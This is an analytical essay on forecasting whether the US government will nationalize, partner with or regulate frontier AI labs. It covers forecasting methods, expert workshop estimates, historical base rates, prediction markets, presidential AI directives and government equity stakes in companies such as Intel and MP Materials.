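The best direct test of Heuer's technique had disappointing results. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organization to two groups. One group had a half-day of training in the technique and used it on a test problem, while the other used whatever approach it liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They were given 12 facts about him, the share of each tribe with each characteristic, and the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). The correct answer, calculated with Bayes' rule, was a tribe with a 46% probability.

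Thirty-six percent of the trained analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained analysts. Random guessing would have produced 25%. More of the trained analysts took some account of which facts separated the tribes (80%, compared with 32% of the untrained group), but fewer used the population shares (12%, compared with 52%). Heuer's technique gives no guidance on such base rates, and the training may have drawn analysts' attention away from them.

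Analysts also had trouble following the procedure. Only five of the 25 trained analysts chose an answer by counting just the evidence against each tribe, as the technique requires. Nine of the 25 gave final answers that did not match their own tables.

The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and they received only half a day of training. The problem was also much neater than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argue that this should have helped the technique, since real evidence may include deliberate deception. Earlier studies add little. In one that Dhami and colleagues review, with 24 participants, the technique reduced bias toward a favored answer only among people without analytic experience.

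The evidence for conditional trees is more encouraging but concerns a different question. McCaslin and colleagues turned their interviews into 75 forecasting questions, then compared 13 of them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight skilled forecasters supplied the estimates. Nine of the 13 scored higher on value of information than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. If there were no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2.5% of the time.

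Those scores measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, based on estimates that took no more than a minute each. They do not show whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate, and nobody can check that until the questions start to be answered. The interviews also took a lot of work.

A forecast about AI labs is therefore not trustworthy just because it came from a list of signposts. The experiments support a narrower use of these methods. Interviews can turn up better questions than selecting them by popularity, and a table makes it easier to notice evidence that fits every end state. Analysts need to keep the priors in the calculation, because people tend to forget them while scoring evidence. Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative to Heuer's technique, but warn that analysts may need software to help with it. Even with software, analysts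 would still need to choose the likelihoods well.

### Choosing among informative events

Likelihoods are the first criterion, but some informative events are easier to use than others. Six more criteria help in choosing among them: cost, reversibility, lead time, public observability, a fixed threshold and resistance to gaming.

An action is a more useful signpost when it demands more of whoever takes it, because people can easily say things they don't mean. Heuer's chapter includes an invented table of evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In the table, a public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or the reverse. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, since they are more likely if an attack is coming. Similarly, a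 senator's speech about nationalizing AI takes little effort, but a president who spends months persuading Congress to fund a government training center has given up money and political favors that could have gone elsewhere, and would be less likely to do so without a serious plan to use the center.

An end state is a lasting arrangement, so actions that are hard to reverse should count for more. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI reporting. The government can sell a non-voting stake. A statute usually takes more effort to repeal, and handing over model weights may be impossible to undo. Even dramatic measures can be temporary, as the wartime takeover of the railroads was.

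Stronger signposts often give less warning. A law allowing officials to stop and start training is powerful evidence partly because it already meets half of the control test, but by then a lab or a foreign government has little time to prepare. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon an assumption could fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long a response would take. If a lab needs three years to build secure facilities, a sign that appears six months before nationalization comes too late to start building them. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that waiting for certainty can be disastrous. A useful list therefore includes some weak early signs, with modest likelihood ratios, as well as strong late ones.

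Outsiders must also be able to see the event. Anyone can read a statute, a court ruling or a published contract, but a story from one unnamed official is hard to check.

A threshold fixed in advance stops people from changing the standard later. Dewar and colleagues considered how planners would know that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's police force. One peacekeeping mission would not prove it, and they thought that even three of the next four would leave room for argument. "The government becomes more involved with AI labs" is also open to argument. A better signpost would be "By December 31, 2028, a federal agency has legal authority to order a named company to stop a training run." McCaslin and colleagues wrote their questions in this style. In one, they ask, among other things, whether AI systems will limit internet access for more than 10% of a country's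 population for at least three months.

Precise thresholds are easier to game, however. If everyone treats a 10% stake as the sign of nationalization, a government that wants to avoid the label can buy 9.9%. Labs may also call an ordinary sale a "strategic partnership" to impress investors. Ramsey and Boerner suggested grouping indicators by how easily the Soviet bloc could manipulate them, and the same precaution makes sense here. Disguising who holds a decision right is harder than giving a deal a flattering name, so signposts should refer to decision rights wherever possible.

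### When the strongest signs are secret

Some of the events that would best distinguish the end states may never become public. A classified agreement could let officials halt a training run, or give an intelligence agency a copy of a model to run without the lab's permission. The public might see only a vague announcement about cooperation on national security.

In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer's chapter treats this as a failure to distinguish a hypothesis that lacks supporting evidence from one that has been disproved. Analysts who find no sign of an event should ask whether they could realistically expect to see one if the event were happening. If India was hiding its preparations, the fact that analysts saw none was weak evidence that there were none.

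Hearing nothing about a secret measure is weak evidence against nationalization if the measure would probably stay secret. In another invented example, a secret directive gives officials the power to halt frontier training. The chance of such a directive is 0.8 under nationalization, 0.2 under partnership and 0.05 under arm's-length regulation. If the public would certainly learn of any directive, then by Bayes' rule hearing nothing would cut the probability of nationalization from 10% to about 2.5%. If the public had only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, whatever the end state, hearing nothing would cut it to just 9.4%. A confirmed leak would raise it to about 42% in either case.

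Some plans also leave few traces. *Watchman for All Seasons*, a Cold War article on warning, points out that a Soviet missile attack would need so little preparation that there might be almost no indicators, while a full mobilization of conventional forces would probably produce enough for a warning. The government could likewise take control of AI labs visibly or almost invisibly. A new government laboratory would need land, power, staff and money from Congress, while a secret amendment to an existing contract might need only a few signatures.

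Observers can also look for public side effects of secret decisions, such as unexplained budget lines, construction of secure buildings, or a lab that stops describing models it would once have announced. The likelihood ratios for these clues should stay modest, because labs also keep quiet to protect trade secrets and build secure facilities to keep out thieves. A record of signposts should separate events that observers looked for and could have seen from those that would probably have stayed hidden, because finding no public law is real evidence that none was passed, while finding no classified directive should hardly change anyone's estimate.

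## Forecasts and historical base rates for government control

Observers need a starting probability before they can use signposts to update it. Published estimates of the chance that the US government will nationalize frontier AI run from 4% to 78%. Much of that range comes from different definitions, and the rest from disagreement about what the government will do.

### The 2025 workshop

The most careful estimate comes from the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the source of the two-part control test. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the paper, listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Six forecasters and five policy specialists took part. The specialists had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

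The question concerned "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and model designs. In principle, an experiment could identify such a system. Some teams would work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which were which. Participants had to assume that a US developer built the world's first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and estimate the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. They therefore didn't forecast whether AIR-10 will arrive by 2035 or whether China will build it first.

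The three-hour online session followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method that does not require experts to agree. After some training in forecasting, participants privately entered their estimates and reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at data on past US innovations, discussed their disagreements and submitted final estimates, which the organizers averaged.

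The average probability was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy specialists 40%. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the probability a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would assign. These ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

| Form of government-led project | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% | Officials need not pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
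| One willing private contractor | 9% | Labs want to build AIR-10 anyway and would gain funding | Officials would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could nationalize a company before the project starts | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and compute |
| Company nationalized partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Officials may not realize which training run matters |
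| Company compelled by law | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough | Labs need no compulsion to build what they already want to build |

The consortium ranked first partly because its definition is broad enough to cover any mixture of public and private labs. One participant also thought it might need only coordination, not a large appropriation from Congress. Participants gave the military or the intelligence agencies a 46% chance of controlling a government-led project, and the rest to civilian bodies such as the Energy Department.

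### What the 34% covers

The workshop put the chance of nationalization at 4% in the paper's narrow sense, where the government takes over a private project partway through, and at 34% under the control test, which all five forms meet.

Neither figure is the chance of formal nationalization. If the government bought most of a lab's shares before the training run began, the lab would count as a government laboratory, and a consortium could also include nationalized companies. The 4% covers cases in which officials take over only the project team or the unfinished weights, while shareholders keep the company.

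The other 66% covers all other outcomes. These include partnership and arm's-length regulation, but also a government seizing the model a week after a lab finishes it, or losing the race to AIR-10 and then building something more powerful. Nobody at the workshop split the 66% among these outcomes. Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, which could mean anything from faster building permits to a shared say over release.

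### A small panel with settled opinions

With so few participants, one person's answer can noticeably change the averages. If one policy specialist had answered 30 points higher, the specialists' average would have risen by six points and the overall average by almost three. The 12-point gap between specialists and forecasters could therefore be due to two people's answers. People who accepted the invitation may also have found a government project more plausible than those who declined. Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried three other statistical methods and got broadly similar results, but changing the method can't correct for who chose to attend.

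Participants' estimates changed little during the workshop. Their first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. That figure would be the same if everyone had raised their estimate by ten points, but the individual revisions were also small on average. Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data had led them to raise their estimates. They saw the data only after giving their first estimates, so they may have anchored on those. They may also have already known the main arguments.

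The 34% is an average of opinions that stayed far apart. At the end, the two forecasters with the lowest estimates considered 0–35% and 1–40% reasonable, so the group's average was near the top of both ranges.

### Who controlled past innovations

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, but deciding which cases are comparable to advanced AI is difficult. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 US innovations in five reference classes, each of which shares a feature with AIR-10, and calculated how often a government-led project had built and acquired the technology.

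| Reference class | Shared feature | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | Same field | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | Uses across the whole economy | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Technical difficulty | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Cost of more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |

Participants could weight these classes in an interactive tool. Equal weights gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The participants' final average was 25 points lower, so most of them evidently thought AI differs from the typical case in the table.

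There was good reason to discount the megaprojects. Governments tend to lead very expensive projects because they have more money than any company, but AI companies were already spending on that scale in 2025. The past AI developments probably understate the likelihood of government control, since most of them had little military value when they appeared. In none of the 35 cases did the government nationalize a project partway through, which supports a low probability for that form of control.

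An earlier set of cases, also compiled by Anderson-Samways, gives a lower rate. The US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023, or 28%. Control means the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The counts include fractions because several parties shared some inventions. The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars at today's scale and 24% for cheaper ones. But the government controlled three of only eight expensive projects, so reclassifying one would change that rate by more than 12 points.

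The earlier set includes foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the US government had little chance to control. The workshop left these out because it assumed a US developer, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets. The two sets also share a compiler and three categories, so they should not count as independent evidence.

The coding of the earlier set is also open to challenge. It classes the airplane as a private invention because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, although aircraft makers were working for the government by the Second World War. It also puts the decoding of the human genome outside government control, even though the US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. If AI were coded the same way as the airplane, it would count as private whatever happens next, because researchers outside government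 invented neural networks decades ago. One defense is that nobody knows whether the decisive step in AI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge training run or a new combination of existing methods, so the historical cases can reasonably mix different stages. That justifies including some early inventions, but governments usually take an interest once a technology works, and counting inventors leaves out that later involvement.

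### Predictions from 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of government control in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be the country's most important defense project. His definition of AGI is close to AIR-10, but "some form" of project is a looser standard than the workshop's.

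The prediction's deadline has not passed. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded it "Open" because national security involvement was growing but no formal project existed. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, the labs had not merged voluntarily and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create such a project.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American lab, OpenBrain. The Defense Department begins contracting with the lab directly in late 2026. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalizing it, but the president sides with tech industry leaders who oppose the idea and only adds security requirements to the contract. After Chinese spies steal the lab's weights, military and intelligence staff join its security team. The lab later signs a contract that gives the government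 more control, and in one of the two endings the United States combines its leading AI projects. That ending resembles the consortium that workshop participants thought most likely.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario places in February 2027 would happen in early 2028, but a political crisis could come before the technology reaches that point.

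Forecasters on the platform Metaculus were more skeptical in 2025, giving a 13% chance that "transformative AI" would come from a "government project". The gap between this and the workshop's 34% may be smaller than it looks, because the workshop's comparable figure is at most 22% if a "government project" excludes work by a single private company. Also excluding the consortium lowers it to 8%.

### Prediction markets and current odds

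More recent estimates mostly concern government control of a company. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) had 82 forecasters. Traders on Kalshi bet real money on a similar question, and PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* and Octagon AI have published that market's prices. Manifold's play-money questions include *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, and CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* tracks another.

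| Event | Source | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | 20% |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi, via PredictMarketCap | March 2026 | 37% |
| The same | Kalshi, via Octagon AI | Spring 2026 | 40% |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | November 2024 | 37% |
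| The same | Manifold | April 2025 | 30% |
| The same | Manifold | February 2026 | 21% |
| A top US lab nationalized by 2030 | Manifold | February 2025 | 42% |
| The same | Manifold, via CoinRithm | June 2026 | 65% |
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 2030 | Manifold | 2025 | 78% |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 2030 | Manifold | 2025 | 47% |

Changing "soft" to "hard" lowers the probability by 31 points. Less obvious differences in wording also matter. The Kalshi question covers any private AI company, so the takeover of a small, failing firm might count. The question about OpenAI requires dominant and "somewhat exclusive" control, so it might exclude a case where a government runs its own copy of a model while OpenAI keeps selling access to another. That arrangement could still meet the workshop's test.

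The odds for OpenAI fell while the odds for a top lab rose. The questions and dates differ, so both movements could be reasonable, but neither figure is very reliable. Only 39 people had forecast on the question about a top lab. The odds on the OpenAI question jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays, although the government had done nothing new. On Kalshi, the price dropped nine points on April 16, 2026 and recovered two days later for no apparent reason. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, and since each pays one dollar, a few hundred dollars could have produced the 40% figure.

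### Choosing a prior

Current market prices are a poor prior for scoring the events of 2023 to 2026 because traders have already reacted to those events, so scoring them again would count the same evidence twice. The workshop has a milder version of this problem because its participants knew what had happened up to early 2025. The historical rates avoid the problem but depend heavily on which cases are chosen.

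About 30% is a reasonable prior for nationalization if a US developer builds AIR-10 first and by 2035. This is close to the professional forecasters' 28% and a little below the full panel's average. A government might take control only after the first AIR-10, which would raise the figure, or run a wartime project and then hand it back, which would lower it. Giving partnership and arm's-length regulation 35% each is only a placeholder, because none of these forecasts separates the two.

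Any conclusion should also be tested with priors of 10% and 60%, roughly the ends of the workshop's range. By Bayes' rule, an event five times as likely under nationalization as under the alternatives would raise a 10% prior to 36%, a 30% prior to 68%, and a 60% prior to 88%. Even after evidence that strong, people who started at opposite ends of the range would disagree about whether nationalization was more likely than not.

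## Official doctrine on government and AI companies

The easiest evidence to find for updating a prior of about 30% for nationalization is what presidents and legislators have put in writing. Friendly words about industry reveal very little, because a government can call itself the labs' partner whatever it intends. A president's instructions giving a named official a task and a deadline are more informative, because they show which decision rights the government is trying to get and which it is content to leave with the labs.

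### The 2023 order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, made one firm demand of AI labs, based on the Defense Production Act. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require continuing reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. A model met this definition even if the lab added safeguards.

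Each company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, these requirements applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

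Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. Officials would therefore know about any single site that could produce a covered model within weeks.

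The labs got modest help in return. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write testing guidelines and help provide test environments. The Energy Department was to build tools to check whether models could assist with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Industry experts could also sit on a new advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure.

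Hastings-Woodhouse calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but notes that it never required companies to run particular evaluations. Before NIST finished its guidance, a lab had to report results on biological weapons risks only if it had chosen to test for them.

### The 2024 memorandum

A year later Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Writers cite it as both NSM-24 and NSM-25, but the official text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is numbered NSM-25. The Federation of American Scientists' list of Biden's memoranda has a July 2024 directive on fentanyl as NSM-24 and the AI memorandum as "NSM 25 (?)", so the number was evidently unclear for a while.

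The memorandum added voluntary testing to the compulsory reports. The labs' main contact in government was to be the Commerce Department's U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". If a model looked dangerous, the institute could send the developer its findings and recommendations, but it could not delay the release.

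Other agencies were to run classified tests, with the NSA examining offensive cyber capability and the Energy Department examining nuclear risks. The Energy Department also had to set up the technical and legal means to move privately owned models into its facilities quickly and securely. This requirement came closer than anything else in the memorandum to giving the government its own model, but it applied only to voluntary testing.

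The main attractions for the labs were protection and talent. Biden told agencies to speed up visas for people working on sensitive technologies, streamline permits for data centers and power plants, and find the points where foreign spies could most easily damage or infiltrate the AI supply chain. The memorandum also classed model weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. The interagency committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to these artifacts.

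The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence led the work on buying and using AI. All these instructions bound federal agencies, but the labs were free to decline. Many had deadlines too late for Biden to enforce. The 90-day tasks were due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the deadline for testing two models was in April.

### The revocation and the Action Plan

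Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* list the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. In a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to help write an action plan. The two orders bound agencies but placed no requirements on the labs. They ended the legal basis for the compulsory reports and offered companies only relief from regulation.

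Biden had issued NSM-25 to carry out a section of the revoked order, but the memorandum stayed formally in place for more than 16 months of Trump's presidency.

The plan appeared on July 23, 2025. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), criticizes Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also says, unusually directly, that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer". That passage is mainly about encouraging open-weight models, so it would be a stretch to read it as a considered promise never to interfere with the release of a dangerous model.

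The plan places few demands on labs unless they sell language models to the government, which must be "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". It offers labs federal land for data centers, faster permits, and help from defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies against hackers and disloyal insiders. CAISI would evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, among many other tasks. The Commerce Department would also keep working with frontier developers to understand national security risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

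America's AI Action Plan proposes that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power during a national emergency. In a war, the military could then get computing power ahead of a lab that rents it, whatever the lab's own contracts with the government allowed. But *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. Agencies would have to turn each one into a rule, a contract or a budget request.

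### What survived the change of president

Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Three days earlier, he had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. The two memoranda cover the same subjects, so the two presidents' policies can be compared.

| | 2023 order (Biden) | 2024 memorandum (Biden) | 2025 plan (Trump) | 2026 memorandum (Trump) |
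|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Labs must report red-team results | Voluntary tests before release, some of them classified | Commerce keeps studying weapons risks with labs | Joint red-team exercises with willing companies |
| **Security of weights** | Labs must report who holds weights and how they protect them | Weights become "critical technical artifacts" | Help against hackers and insiders; standards for high-security data centers | Help with vetting staff and securing data centers |
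| **Government use** | Trials of AI for finding flaws in government software | Faster buying from competing vendors; limits on risky uses | Wide access for federal staff; priority compute in emergencies | Rapid access to several vendors' models; no vendor may be able to disable a system |
| **Foreign theft** | Cloud companies would report foreigners training large models | Spy agencies look for threats; investment reviews consider access to weights | Defense and intelligence agencies work with labs on protection | Agencies share threat intelligence and help stop rivals copying models through their outputs |

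The voluntary parts of Biden's policy survived best under Trump. Both presidents wanted officials and labs to test models together, and both offered the labs help against foreign spies. Under NSPM-11, that help can include joint security research and the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes both a call for deeper partnerships with AI companies and orders to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries.

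Trump's staff presented the change as a much sharper break. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single vendors. The second charge is hard to reconcile with NSM-25 itself, in which Biden told procurement officials to seek a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. Both presidents' written policy was to buy from several companies, though practice may have differed.

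The compulsory reports are gone, and so is much of the detail on civil liberties. NSM-25 called for a framework that would ban some government uses of AI and require risk assessments for others. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 refers to constitutional rights and privacy law but gives agencies little guidance on how to respect them.

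Unlike Biden's memorandum, NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. A lab can avoid these requirements by not selling to national security agencies, but if it sells to them, it gives up some of its say over how they use its models.

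### Two proposals that go further

Neither president proposed taking over the labs, but two documents from Congress and its advisers raised the possibility. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse records. Private contractors did much of the work in the original Manhattan Project, but the government decided what they would build and kept the bombs, so a program that copied it faithfully would meet both halves of the control test.

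The commission can only make recommendations, so it risked little by issuing its report, and nobody had to act on it. Trump's Action Plan, released the following summer, instead gave the government the job of creating conditions for "private-sector-led innovation". The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science and national security, also works partly through partnerships with companies.

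In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The bill would direct the Energy Department to study nationalization, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026).

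That provision is a small part of a nearly 300-page draft, most of which has little to do with a takeover. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the bill would treat AI systems as products and let users or the government sue over the harm they cause. It would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law and create an Energy Department program to evaluate dangers such as loss of control over an AI system. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that the bill would override state law and rewrite copyright liability. Lawsuits and general federal rules are the usual tools of arm's-length regulation, so searching the draft for the word "nationalization" would give a misleading impression of it.

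The Cairo Review treats the reference to nationalization as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Governments study many emergencies that they neither want nor expect, and a study would not give officials authority over a training run. The draft is also a poor guide to Republican opinion in general. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees it as a radical departure from the Action Plan's light-touch approach. Still, a law requiring the study would be worth watching, because officials with a finished plan could act much faster in a crisis.

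### Does continuity point to partnership?

The case for reading these texts as evidence of partnership has four premises:

1. Biden and Trump disagreed sharply about AI regulation, so they would not have kept the same policies out of shared ideology.
2. The policies that survived are cooperative: voluntary testing, help with security, and government purchases from several private labs.
3. Opposed presidents kept them because they serve lasting needs. The government wants models that only the labs can build, and the labs want protection from foreign spies that they can't easily provide for themselves.
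4. Those needs will still exist when AI reaches human level, and will lead the government and the labs to share major decisions.

The first-day revocation shows that the disagreement was real, and it makes the survival of the other policies more informative. A president can drop a memorandum with a signature, so a lack of time or votes probably doesn't explain why Trump kept Biden's policies. When he did replace NSM-25, the new version still offered the labs testing and security partnerships. His leaving NSM-25 in place for the previous 16 months is weaker evidence, since it could reflect neglect as easily as approval.

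A lab that accepts a voluntary test or a warning about Chinese hackers is cooperating with the government but is not yet its partner, because they share information and not decisions. Governments give similar help to banks and power companies, which they regulate at arm's length. The new limits on vendors are better evidence of partnership because they affect a decision right, but they are the part of NSPM-11 that did not come from Biden, so continuity can't explain them.

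The strongest reason for doubt is that doctrine tends to follow events. In July 2025 the Action Plan left release decisions to developers. By the following June, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over military use, Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do to a computer network, and the government had restricted access to Fable 5. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a move from giving companies a relatively free hand to a "more cautious, custodial stance". The title of Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes much the same shift. If a year of events could change policy that much, a serious AI-enabled attack could change it again, perhaps beyond partnership. The military's lasting dependence on the labs could push policy in the same direction.

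Presidential doctrine is also easy to reverse. NSPM-11 includes the standard statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a lab could not sue to keep the promised help. The public does not have the whole policy either. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 within 90 days.

Together, the texts justify a modest update. A reasonable guess is that this degree of continuity is about 1.5 times as likely on the way to partnership or nationalization as on the way to arm's-length regulation. Starting probabilities of 30% for nationalization and 35% for each of the others then become about 34% for nationalization, 40% for partnership and 26% for arm's-length regulation. Nationalization also becomes more likely because a government that later took control of the labs would probably have begun by testing their models, securing their weights and making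 sure its own staff could use them.

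## Equity stakes, revenue sharing and board seats

Presidential doctrine barely covers ownership, but the Trump administration has been quickly buying stakes in companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counts 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion for equity or something close to it by late July 2026. None was with a frontier lab, but President Trump said in June that AI companies might be next.

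News reports call most of these deals "stakes", although they leave the government with very different powers. Five arrangements are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Decision rights it would gain at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Shares without votes, or with votes pledged to the board | Part of the profits |
| Voting stake | Votes in proportion to its shares | Part of the profits and a say in who runs the company |
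| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Whatever is on the list |
| Revenue share | A cut of certain sales | Part of the income |
| Government board seat | One director's vote and a view of the company's plans | A small say in managers and strategy |

Equity stakes, revenue sharing and board seats don't automatically give the government a model to run. With a majority of the votes, the government could elect directors willing to hand over the weights, and a golden share could require its consent for training runs, but actual deals have dealt with factories, foreign owners and money.

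### Intel and MP Materials

The government's largest holding is also among those that give it the least control. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for about $8.9 billion. The government had already promised Intel this money. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion came from accelerated grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

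The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with a few exceptions. It can vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, or that would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The second exception could matter a great deal at an AI lab, because a government bound by the same terms would be free to vote against a shareholder proposal to stop selling to the Pentagon.

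Intel's agreement also discourages it from selling control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel owns less than 51% of that business, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Roytburg valued the government's original stake at $42 billion in July 2026, or about $97 a share. At that price, the extra shares would be worth some $18 billion more than the government paid for them, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who therefore have a strong reason to oppose a sale.

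The deal increased the government's ownership of Intel but left it with fewer conditions to enforce. The Commerce Department released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement, and Roytburg reports that it also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion.

The Pentagon got more control for less money at MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock convertible into ordinary shares, along with a warrant to buy more. Together these would amount to 15% of the company, enough to make the Pentagon its largest shareholder, according to MP Materials (2025). Under the deal's conditions, listed in *Inside the MP Materials Deal* by Mason, Sainz and colleagues, the company needs Pentagon consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board or to make certain sales of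 equity or assets. It also had to end share buybacks and stop selling to some foreign customers.

These powers come from the contract, so the Pentagon could have negotiated them without buying shares. The company also depends on the Pentagon for income. The Pentagon guarantees a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product for ten years. That was reportedly about twice the Chinese market price when the deal was signed. The Pentagon has also promised that all the magnets from a new factory will have buyers for a decade. An AI lab with a similar guarantee would find it hard to refuse a request from the department that provided it, even if its shareholders objected.

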